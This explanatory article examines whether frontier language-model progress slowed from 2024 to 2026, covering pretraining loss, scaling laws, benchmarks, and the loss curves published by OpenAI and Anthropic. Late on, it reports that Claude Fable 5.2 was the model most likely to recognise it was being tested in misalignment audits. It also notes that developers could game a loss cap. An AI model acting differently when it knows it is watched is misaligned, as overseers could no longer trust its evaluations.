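# Whether frontier language-model progress has slowed, and how to read developers' claims about their own models

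## What counts as progress, and why people disagree about it

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from examples to read and produce text. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose language models at a given date. A small number of companies, usually called "developers" or "labs", train and sell them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. Since late 2024, researchers, journalists and customers have argued over whether new models still improve as quickly as before, and how much to trust what developers publish about their own products.

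Some of the disagreement is about evidence, but much of it arises because people use "slowed" to mean different things. To understand why, readers need to know how developers make and test these models.

### How developers make a frontier model

Training begins with pretraining, in which the developer collects a very large body of text, including computer code, and has the model predict it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the right tokens become slightly more probable. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist describes the result as a predictor trained on a very large corpus, and most other methods in the field as ways of harnessing it (Pachocki, 2026).

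Pretraining loss is the average error of those predictions on text the model has not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Give the model the first three words, look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", and take the negative natural logarithm. Do the same for every token in the test text and average the results:

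loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token | all the tokens before it)

Loss, also called log-perplexity, is lower when a model assigns higher probabilities to the right tokens. A probability of 0.5 for the right token adds 0.69 to the sum, a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.11, and a probability of 1 adds nothing. An average loss of 0.69 per token is equivalent to the uncertainty in a choice between two equally likely tokens.

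After pretraining, a model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Developers therefore show it examples of good answers and then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes the behaviour that scores well more likely. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), lists solving science problems and writing code among the things models learn at this stage, and points out that pretraining loss does not depend on this stage. A developer can therefore improve its product a great deal without changing its pretraining loss.

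Reinforcement learning is easiest to apply to tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as working out a sum with a known result or writing a program that must pass a set of tests. Developers used such tasks to produce reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1, in September 2024, and nearly every major lab had followed by the end of 2025, according to the programmer Simon Willison's annual review, *2025* (Willison, 2025). Working at length takes extra computation each time someone uses the model. This is called inference scaling, in contrast to model scaling, which means building larger models and training them on more data.

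### How benchmarks work

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. SWE-bench, a well-known example, measures the share of real problems in the code of popular open-source software that a model fixes. The journalist Garrison Lovely (2025), in *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?*, noted that the best score on the verified version of SWE-bench rose from 4.4% to about 72% in roughly a year. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts different tests on one chart by expressing each year's best score as a percentage of the human score on the same tasks, so 105% means 5% better than the human baseline.

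Scores like these can stop moving, or move for the wrong reason. A benchmark is saturated when scores are so near the maximum that it no longer separates models. If the answer key to a 100-question test is wrong on three questions, two models that score 96 and 97 may differ greatly in ability without the test showing it. On a chart, saturation looks like a slowdown because the curve goes flat. Stanford HAI found that tests designed to stay hard for years now saturate within months.

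Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in the training data. If that data includes a web page with a competition problem and its solution, a model may answer correctly just by recalling the solution. In 2025, critics said Meta might have trained Llama 4 on benchmark test data, which Meta disputed.

A model by itself only produces text. The scaffold, or harness, is the software around it that supplies tools, memory and instructions. With a coding scaffold such as Anthropic's Claude Code, the model can open files, run a program, read the error message and try again.

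A low score can reflect a weak model or poor elicitation, which is the work of getting a model to show the ability it has through prompts, tools and scaffolding. The computer scientists Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor give an example in their December 2024 essay *Is AI progress slowing down?* Their benchmark CORE-Bench asks models to reproduce research results from the code that came with the papers. The best set-up scored 38% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an ordinary model, and only 24% with o1-mini, a reasoning model. They attribute this partly to scaffolds with prompts written for ordinary models, and partly to o1-mini's apparent lack of training in tool use. The evaluation group METR, which compared AI systems with human experts on machine-learning tasks in November 2024, also said that it had put limited effort into the set-up and strongly expected better elicitation to raise the results.

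### Four meanings of "slowed"

*Is pretraining loss falling more slowly?* Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. The figures come from developers, who rarely released them before November 2026.

*Are benchmark scores rising more slowly?* Outsiders can measure the scores of any model they can access. Once models score near the maximum on a benchmark, it can no longer show much further progress, so researchers also combine many benchmarks into a capability index, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, or estimate a time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long the task takes a human, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

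*Are models becoming useful for new work more slowly?* Usefulness tends to arrive in jumps. In *2026 in LLMs (so far)*, Willison (2026) calls Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, both from November 2025, incremental improvements. Yet inside their coding scaffolds they crossed what he calls "an invisible line", from making frequent mistakes to being reliable enough for a programmer to use daily. A model can also improve from 60% to 80% on a task without anyone handing the task over to it. Narayanan and colleagues describe a capability-reliability gap and ask the reader to imagine a food delivery app that works 80% of the time.

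Whether new releases feel like smaller steps depends on who is using them, what they use them for, and how often companies release. Lovely argued in January 2025 that most people would not notice large gains on doctoral-level science questions, since they never ask any. A developer that ships every two months will seem to take smaller steps than one that ships every two years, even if both improve at the same rate. Heavy users can be unsure too. In *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, Willison (2026) could not decide whether Claude Fable 5.2, which he was using constantly, was a turning point or one more increment.

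A hypothetical case shows how much the answers can differ. A developer releases one model a year. Between model A and model B, it barely changes pretraining and spends its money on reinforcement learning for programming.

| Measure | Usual yearly step | Step from A to B | Has progress slowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | falls by 0.04 | falls by 0.01 | Yes |
| Score on a coding benchmark | up 10 points | up 25 points, from 55% to 80% | No, it has sped up |
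| Kinds of task a bookkeeping firm hands over | two more | two more | No change |
| Users who prefer the new model in a blind comparison | 70% | 55% | Yes |

The users in the last row mostly want help with letters and recipes, and model A already wrote good letters. Four people who each quote a different row of the table could disagree about progress even though each quotes it accurately.

Real models with similar pretraining losses also differ in capability. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly equal pretraining losses but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied open-weight reasoning models, whose weights anyone can download. Ivanov estimated that among models with the same pretraining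 loss, scores on the Epoch index still rose about half as fast as the best open-weight score did overall.

Assessments of progress depend on their dates as much as on the measures used. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, sees little change in OpenAI's pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then a huge leap during 2026. Someone who said in mid-2025 that OpenAI's pretraining had stalled need not disagree with someone who says in December 2026 that it is advancing rapidly.

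### The main positions

One camp holds that progress has plateaued, with larger models trained on more data bringing smaller and smaller gains. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in *CONFIRMED* in November 2024 that "scaling is running out", a view he had argued that April. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made a similar remark about computing power, also in November. In August 2025 the computer scientist Cal Newport presented OpenAI's GPT-5 as the latest sign of a stall in The New Yorker's *What if A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* Earlier that year Dean Valentine, who runs a security start-up, had complained that what his firm saw in use did not match the models' rising scores.

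Others see rapid but narrow gains, concentrated in tasks that a computer can check. In December 2024, Narayanan and colleagues expected uneven progress, with quick improvement in coding and mathematics but little in writing or translation. The main question is whether models generalise, meaning that they also improve on tasks their training did not target. Both sides can cite a finding that the research group Epoch AI published in April 2026. Progress sped up on three of the four measures it examined when reasoning models arrived. It did not speed up on the fourth, which was built from a coding benchmark that allows five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI tentatively explains this by suggesting that recent reinforcement learning had not focused on such conditions.

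The third position is that progress is accelerating generally. Lovely leaned towards this view in January 2025. By November 2026 Mowshowitz held it firmly, as did Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Both relied on a METR investigation of Anthropic, which Mowshowitz summarises in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). By his summary, METR's central estimate is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR also found that AI's own contribution to AI research probably accounts for most of the increase, according to the same summary.

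Several people do not fit neatly into any of these camps. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, judged that progress that year was somewhat faster than the historical rate, at least in software engineering, but included no very large jumps. The pseudonymous nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, suggested in November 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had each sped up once, when each adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, and that observers had mistaken these two one-time speedups at different dates for a continuing acceleration. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, granted that current models are impressive but argued that their performance on real work lags far behind extrapolations from benchmarks.

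### From the "wall" reports to December 2026

- November 2024: The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg report diminishing returns from larger models at leading developers. TIME relays doubts inside OpenAI about an unreleased model, Orion.
- 20 December 2024: OpenAI announces o3, about three and a half months after o1.
- 20 January 2025: DeepSeek releases R1, a Chinese reasoning model.
- 24 February 2025: Anthropic introduces Claude Code alongside Claude 3.7 Sonnet.
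- 7 August 2025: OpenAI releases GPT-5, and talk of a plateau revives.
- November 2025: GPT-5.1, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 appear within two weeks of one another.
- April 2026: Anthropic announces Claude Mythos and withholds it from general release, citing its ability to find and exploit security flaws.
- June 2026: Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos that refuses security work. Three days later US export controls take it off the market until 1 July.
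- 22 September 2026: Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5.
- November 2026: OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra. Willison (2026) describes the first reactions as mixed, with scores on various benchmarks a little below those of Claude Fable 5.2.
- 22 November 2026: OpenAI publishes the pretraining losses of its models since GPT-3.5. Two days later Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report a sharp acceleration since the start of the year.
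- 4 December 2026: Anthropic publishes its own loss curve. The leading public models are now Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4.

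## Pretraining loss in the developers' own records

For most of the debate about a slowdown, nobody outside the companies could check whether pretraining loss was falling more slowly. Journalists relied on anonymous staff, and critics judged by the finished products. Outsiders can now check for two developers, because OpenAI published figures on 22 November 2026 and Anthropic did so on 4 December. Google has not published comparable figures.

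### From loss to perplexity

Loss is an average of logarithms, which makes it hard to picture. Perplexity is the same quantity with the logarithm undone:

perplexity = e^loss

A model's perplexity is the number of equally likely tokens it would have to choose among to be as uncertain as it is, on average, about the next token. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a loss of 0.69 gives a perplexity of 2 and a loss of 0.91 gives about 2.5. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Equal falls in loss produce equal percentage falls in perplexity, and a fall of 0.1 in loss cuts perplexity by just under 10%, whatever the starting loss.

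Prediction is also equivalent to compression, which is why Pachocki calls a pretrained model a compressor. A program that stores text can give short codes to tokens to which a model assigns a high probability and long codes to the rest. A token with a predicted probability of 1/2 needs one bit and a token at 1/8 needs three, so better predictions make a smaller file. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 team reasoned similarly. According to Weights & Biases, which sells software to machine-learning teams, they preferred loss to task benchmarks and held that a small improvement in loss can bring a disproportionately large change in what a model does. No formula converts an improvement in loss into a change in abilities. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

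### Why the standard scaling law predicts diminishing returns

A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's loss to its size and to the amount of text in its training. The standard form is:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the lowest loss any model can reach, because part of any text is unpredictable, such as the name a programmer picks for a variable. A/N^α is the extra loss from a model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited text. Researchers estimate the constants from a series of smaller training runs. In the best-known fit, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022, both exponents were near 0.3.

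With an exponent of 0.3, making N ten times larger multiplies A/N^α by 10^−0.3, which is about 0.5. Making both N and D ten times larger therefore halves the whole gap between the loss and the floor. The computation needed for training grows roughly with N × D, so this halving costs a hundred times as much computation. OpenAI has historically raised training computation by about that factor with each whole-numbered GPT generation, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). With an invented floor of 0.60 and an invented starting loss of 1.00, the sequence looks like this:

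| Training computation | Loss | Fall since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 1.00 | – |
| 100 units | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 10,000 units | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 1,000,000 units | 0.65 | 0.05 |

Each row uses a hundred times as much computation as the one above it and brings half the improvement. The law therefore predicts disappointing results from larger models, and such a result is not by itself evidence that the law no longer holds. Even if a developer multiplies its computation by the same factor every year, its loss should fall by less each year.

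The constants apply to only one training recipe, though. With cleaner data or a better design, a developer can reach the same loss with less computation, and researchers call this saving a compute multiplier. If loss starts to fall faster year on year, either computation is growing faster or the recipe is improving faster than before.

### The reports of November 2024

The Information reported on 9 November 2024 that Orion, OpenAI's planned next flagship, had improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Some employees doubted that it was reliably better at tasks such as coding. Two days later Reuters described delays and disappointing results at several labs trying to surpass GPT-4. Bloomberg added that Google's next Gemini model was falling short of internal expectations and that Anthropic was behind schedule with Claude 3.5 Opus.

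The most prominent named source was Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left that year to start Safe Superintelligence. He told Reuters that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. He said the 2010s had been the age of scaling and now everyone was looking for the next thing. At the NeurIPS conference in December, he said the reason was that computing power keeps growing but the supply of text does not, because there is only one internet. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, acknowledged that scaling laws were only empirical regularities and pointed to a new one, based on using extra computation when a model answers. Other executives publicly denied that there was any wall.

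Nobody published a loss curve, so readers could not tell which of three explanations accounted for the disappointment. An unhappy employee would have described them all in much the same way. Training runs might have failed for technical reasons, the scaling law might have stopped holding at that size, or the law might have held but predicted an improvement too small to justify the cost.

### What OpenAI published

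Pachocki's post gives the log-perplexity of 13 models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured it on a fixed set of text from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. Private code has an advantage as a test because it is unlikely to appear in training data collected from the web.

The figures for the two oldest models below come from a summary of the post, overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The others appear in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's reply, which also gives scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

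| OpenAI model | Loss | Perplexity | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | not given |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | not given |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 2.47 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 2.47 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.40 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 2.46 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 2.14 | 176.4 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 2.08 | not public |

Cotra, Denain and Tom Cunningham at METR fitted two connected straight lines to OpenAI's points, leaving out the unreleased model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until a breakpoint in February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after it, which is 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give ratios from four to ten, according to Techkoll's Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

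Converted to perplexity, the two rates are:

- before the break: e^−0.022 = 0.978, a fall of about 2% a year
- after the break: e^−0.156 = 0.856, a fall of about 14% a year

Getting from GPT-4o's loss to GPT-6.2 Astra's would take OpenAI six and a half years at the old rate and eleven months at the new one.

The size of the break depends heavily on which models count. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.5, a 2026 model, has about the same loss as GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. Part of the steep decline therefore only returned OpenAI to a level it had already reached with a larger model. If only record lows count, loss fell by about 0.017 a year between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, and by about 0.067 a year between GPT-4.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra. The rate of decline still rose almost fourfold, which is at the bottom of METR's range.

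According to overfeed.news, Pachocki says that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and he expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68. Perplexity happens to fall below 2 in that range. If the 2026 rate held, OpenAI's unreleased model would be less than three months from 0.70. His forecast rests on the general pattern that lower loss has brought new abilities, and Yudkowsky's remark applies to it too.

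### What the flat years show

On these figures, the reports of November 2024 were largely right about pretraining at OpenAI. Loss fell by less than 0.01 between GPT-4 in March 2023 and o3 in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 was still close to GPT-4's level in December 2025. Raschka reads the same chart as confirmation that pretraining never plateaued. His reading holds for the curve as a whole, and GPT-4.5 supports it, but it poorly describes most models OpenAI sold between 2023 and 2025.

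The models kept improving even though the loss barely changed. Mainly because of reinforcement learning, o1 scored 15.5 index points above GPT-4o at practically the same loss, and o3 scored another 6.5 points higher. By comparison, Claude Fable 5.1 scored about 5 points above Fable 5 on the same index. The pretraining reports were mostly correct, but it was wrong to infer from them that the products would stop improving.

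Orion was released as GPT-4.5, and its results help clarify what kind of disappointment the employees had described. Its loss was about 0.03 below GPT-4o's, so a larger pretraining run did lower the loss. But its index score was only 137, below that of o1, which had a higher loss and had come out months earlier. At least in this case, more pretraining still worked, but reinforcement learning was the better use of resources.

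Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 that, until 2024, developers typically used roughly a hundred times more computation for pretraining than for the later stages, together called post-training. New reasoning techniques then let them cut pretraining about tenfold and get the same performance. In Epoch AI's example, a developer that had spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could now get equal results with $20 million and $2 million. OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less computation than GPT-4.5 for this reason. Its competitors were close behind, and applying the new methods to a model of GPT-4.5's size would have taken too much time and too many experiments.

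So a loss curve can be flat because of a developer's decision as well as a technical obstacle, and at OpenAI both seem to have played a part. Epoch AI did not expect the decision to last, because developers were increasing post-training computation so quickly that it would soon make up a large part of the total budget. It expected the easy savings to end within a year or so, and predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training computation than GPT-4.5.

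OpenAI also faced an obstacle that was partly specific to the company. After Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, The Information reported that the model's quality came from improvements in pretraining, an area in which OpenAI had recently struggled. If pretraining had reached a general limit in 2024, Google could not have gained so much from it a year later. Sutskever's remark about a plateau therefore describes OpenAI's record better than the industry's.

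### Whether the 2026 break is real

Explaining the break first requires checking whether OpenAI measured loss the same way throughout. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz, who relays the concern, doubts it but does not rule it out.

One candidate is the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Loss is an average per token, so it depends on how many tokens the text is cut into. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 300. If one model's tokenizer cuts the passage into 300 tokens and the other's into 250, their average losses are 1.0 and 1.2. OpenAI switched to a tokenizer with about twice the vocabulary between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the published figures may not correct for this.

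The change to a larger vocabulary could distort the flat years, but it is a weak explanation for the steep ones. A larger vocabulary usually means fewer and longer tokens, which raises the loss per token, so an uncorrected change would have hidden some real progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The change also happened in 2024, two years too early to produce a break in February 2026. A vocabulary change could have produced that break only if it came later and made tokens shorter.

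OpenAI admits that its test set is small, which makes each loss figure less certain. But it tested all the models on the same text, and random error would scatter the points in both directions. That error is unlikely to produce a drop of more than 0.1 between GPT-5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra and then a further drop for the next model.

The test set's content is a bigger worry than its size, because all of it is code from one company. A developer that trains on more code, or more recent code, will get a model that is better at predicting such text, but not necessarily novels or legal documents. Raschka gives the share of code in the training mix as an example of the unglamorous work that still brings gains. Readers can't tell from OpenAI's chart whether the models improved generally or the training data shifted towards code. Testing them on ordinary prose as well would largely settle the question.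 Even if such a shift explained much of the break, the models would still have become much better at predicting code.

### A backlog or AI-assisted research

If the break is mostly real, something changed at OpenAI. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, proposes a dull explanation and calls it the null hypothesis to beat. In this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, while its researchers kept finding improvements that did not reach a released model. Then OpenAI fixed its problems, the improvements arrived together, and spare computing power that had built up in those years allowed several larger runs in quick succession. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. That date is right next to METR's breakpoint.

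The rival explanation is that AI systems now do enough of the research to speed it up. The best evidence for this is the rough doubling of progress that METR found at Anthropic and tentatively attributed mostly to AI. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) adds that Anthropic's training computation did not grow faster over the period, so the extra progress must have come from better research or easier gains. METR thinks factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025, but the published version omits the details.

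That evidence is about a different company and a different measure, since METR judged Anthropic's progress by its capability index. The timing is also a problem. Outside estimates that gw cites put the largest training runs at three to four months, so pretraining for a model that appeared around March 2026 would have started near the end of 2025, after the research behind it was finished. AI assistance was weaker then than later in 2026, so it is a more plausible cause of the continuing fall than of the break itself.

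nostalgebraist has offered a third explanation for Anthropic's faster progress, the late arrival of large-scale reinforcement learning. It may well account for the index scores. It cannot directly account for a fall in pretraining loss, because developers measure loss before that stage begins.

The backlog and AI-assistance explanations lead to different expectations for 2027. If the faster improvement came from a backlog, OpenAI's loss should go back to falling at roughly its former pace once the backlog runs out. If AI systems are driving it, the loss should keep falling at the new rate or faster. The nine months of data since the break are consistent with either explanation, and both may be partly true.

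### Anthropic's curve

A second developer without OpenAI's two lost years offers a partial test. Anthropic's losses look much lower than OpenAI's, but the comparison means nothing. O’Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, explains that loss varies with the tokenizer, the size of its vocabulary and the choice of test text, even between models of identical capacity. Only the shape of each curve is informative. 机器之心 lists these points from Anthropic's charts:

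| Anthropic model | Date | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 |
| Unreleased model | September 2026 | 0.231 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

Loss fell by about 0.017 a year from Claude 1 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 0.026 a year from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Mythos Preview, and 0.043 a year from Mythos Preview to the unreleased model of November 2026. The last figure compares a model that Anthropic had announced with one it had not yet announced, which makes the recent rate look somewhat faster than a like-for-like comparison would. Among announced models, loss fell by 0.013 from Mythos Preview to Claude Fable 5.2, to 0.237, which is about half the fall from Mythos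 Preview to the unreleased model.

METR reached a similar judgement when it updated its analysis. Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but that the change is less clear than OpenAI's, perhaps partly because OpenAI's curve was so flat beforehand. The bigger jump at OpenAI, the company with the backlog, favours gw's account of the sharp break there. But OpenAI's backlog does not explain why Anthropic sped up at all. A moderate acceleration at both companies, plus a backlog at OpenAI, fits the two curves better than either explanation alone.

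Anthropic's three Sonnet models show the same pattern as GPT-4o and o3. Their losses are nearly identical, but their index scores are 130, 132.9 and 140.5.

### Better data or better models

Larger training runs do not seem to explain Anthropic's falling loss. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some at the frontier, each took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, and in many cases far fewer. According to 机器之心, Kaplan's explanation is that better algorithms now contribute more to capability than growth in computation does. In scaling-law terms, Anthropic has been changing the constants more than raising N and D. OpenAI's chart has no information on this, and Raschka would like to see it redrawn with training computation on the horizontal axis.

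Outsiders cannot inspect these recipes, but they can study the public ones. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one published model recipe and one public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The collections ranged from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens of web pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted, to far larger collections that use trained filters to select useful pages. They then trained small models using combinations of recipes and collections, including old recipes with new text and new recipes with old text.

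They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions, because the training data differed too much from model to model to compare loss on a fixed text. They repeated runs to reduce noise. By 2025, better data had cut the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better model design had cut it by a factor of 3.7. Adding the two effects explained 88% of the variation in scores, so the two kinds of improvement were largely independent.

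Patel and Han are careful about extrapolating from their largest runs, which used 10^19 operations, ten million times fewer than the ceiling McCandlish mentioned. A small model has little capacity to waste on bad text, so filtering probably helps it more than it helps a large one. Much work on model design also made huge training runs possible, a benefit that does not show up in experiments with small models. Patel and Han did not study synthetic data, which is text that models write for other models to learn from.

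Their result still bears on Sutskever's argument about the single internet. His argument concerned the quantity of text, and most of the gain Patel and Han measured came from larger and better-filtered collections drawn from that same internet. The gains from filtering a fixed supply must eventually run out. Patel and Han consider it a crucial question whether synthetic data can then provide further gains, and they say they have no active reason to expect a stall. They also cite Ryan Greenblatt's observation that choosing better data looks like work that automated researchers could do by trial and error. If so, AI assistance could speed up the part of pretraining that has mattered most.

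### Kaplan's three objections

Pachocki published OpenAI's figures to support a proposal that developers adopt common limits on loss and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. In his view, loss sums up broad ability in one number, does not saturate as benchmarks do, and is available before the riskier reinforcement learning begins. Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

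Pretraining loss doesn't measure anything that reinforcement learning adds. A cap set between the losses of GPT-4.5 and o3 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, even though o3 was more capable by 12 index points.

A developer under a limit could also easily make its loss look worse. It could change how the learning rate declines at the end of training, add a second training objective, or let the format of the test text drift away from what the model has learned. The finished product would be just as good, and customers don't pay for pretraining loss. To lower an index score, the developer would have to make its product worse or lie. OpenAI and Anthropic drew the existing loss curves before any limit applied, but if limits come into force, a slowdown in published loss will be much weaker evidence of a slowdown in pretraining.

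If pretraining alone hit a limit, developers would be pushed towards heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models, which Kaplan considers more dangerous. Anthropic used automated audits to score four models from the same generation for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better. The score fell with each increase in model size, from 3.19 for the smallest, Claude Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested.

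### Why the indices show no matching break

Kaplan's first objection concerns gains that don't show up in loss. In the 2026 data the opposite happened, and loss fell steeply without a matching change in the trend of either the Epoch index or METR's own capability index. If lower loss reflects greater intelligence, one would expect some acceleration in those indices too.

In a research note of 5 December 2026, the METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich proposed that models also differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens before they answer. On this view, OpenAI improved the use of long reasoning between GPT-4o and o3, while prediction hardly changed. In 2026 the balance shifted toward prediction, which improved quickly. Both indices let models write as much as is useful, so they measure the combined effect, and their trend can stay smooth even when the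 main source of improvement changes. Techkoll adds that METR presents the idea as a hypothesis and reviews such notes less thoroughly than its reports. The hypothesis can be tested, because if it is right, benchmarks that hold the length of the answer fixed should show the break that the indices lack.

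## What benchmark indices and task length show over time

The loss records cover only the two developers that published them, but outsiders can test finished models from every developer. They have two measures that span several years: Epoch AI's capability index and METR's time horizon.

### How a capability index works

An index has to compare models that never took the same tests. Current models would get nearly full marks on the benchmarks of 2023, and GPT-4 would score close to zero on many of today's. School examiners face a similar problem, and statisticians solved it for them with item response theory. The method starts from a table of who answered which question correctly, and estimates the ability of every candidate and the difficulty of every question together. Its usual formula is:

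P(correct) = σ(a(θ − b))

- θ (theta) is the model's ability.
- b is the question's difficulty, on the same scale as ability.
- a is the question's discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates weaker models from stronger ones.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

A model whose ability equals the difficulty of a question has an even chance, because σ(0) = 0.5. With a = 1, a model of ability 2 facing a question of difficulty 0 succeeds with probability σ(2) = 0.88. If the difficulty is 5, the probability drops to σ(−3) = 0.05. The same arithmetic for four models gives:

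| Ability θ | Easy question (b = 0) | Hard question (b = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 2% |
| 2 | 88% | 5% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 50% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 73% |

The step from 5 to 6 is as large as the step from 1 to 2, but it barely changes the score on the easy question. An index can keep rising after its older tests saturate if it includes harder tests and some models have scores on both.

To fit the formula, a computer adjusts all the abilities, difficulties and discriminations until the predictions match the real results as closely as possible. Only differences between abilities affect the predictions, so someone has to choose the scale. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) treats whole benchmarks as the questions and sets the scale by defining Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score as 130 and GPT-5's as 150. Every other model's score shows where it falls relative to those two.

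### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) proposed measuring tasks by the time a skilled human needs, a unit that people already understand. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, by the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), describes the version in use until mid-2026. METR had 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, each with written instructions and a scoring program. About four engineers made timed attempts at a typical task, and METR used the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. For the 29% of tasks with too few usable attempts, an expert set the length instead.

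Each AI model then attempted the tasks repeatedly, and METR fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a human t minutes. A stronger model has a higher α, and β is the drop in the log-odds of success each time task length doubles. At p = 0.5 the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is the t for which log₂(t) = α/β.

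GPT-5 makes a convenient example because tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gave METR's results at two success rates, 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Setting α = 4.01 and β = 0.565 reproduces both, and the curve then gives the rest:

| Time the task takes a human | GPT-5's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 95% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

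METR ignores the model's own working time, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for two hours. Nor does it mean that the model can replace a person for that long. The horizon measures performance only on METR's tasks, all of which came with clear instructions and an automatic check.

Substituting log₂(t) for the difficulty b and α/β for the ability θ in the index formula gives this equation. The main difference is that METR measures a task's difficulty by how long people take to complete it, whereas Epoch AI infers it from the models' results.

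### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

In April 2026 Epoch AI used four measures to test whether progress had sped up since 2023. Two were the ECI and the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, which rises in a straight line when the horizon doubles at a steady rate. Epoch AI built the other two with the item response formula. One combined several sets of competition and research mathematics problems, and the other used WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write code for small and unusual machine-learning problems.

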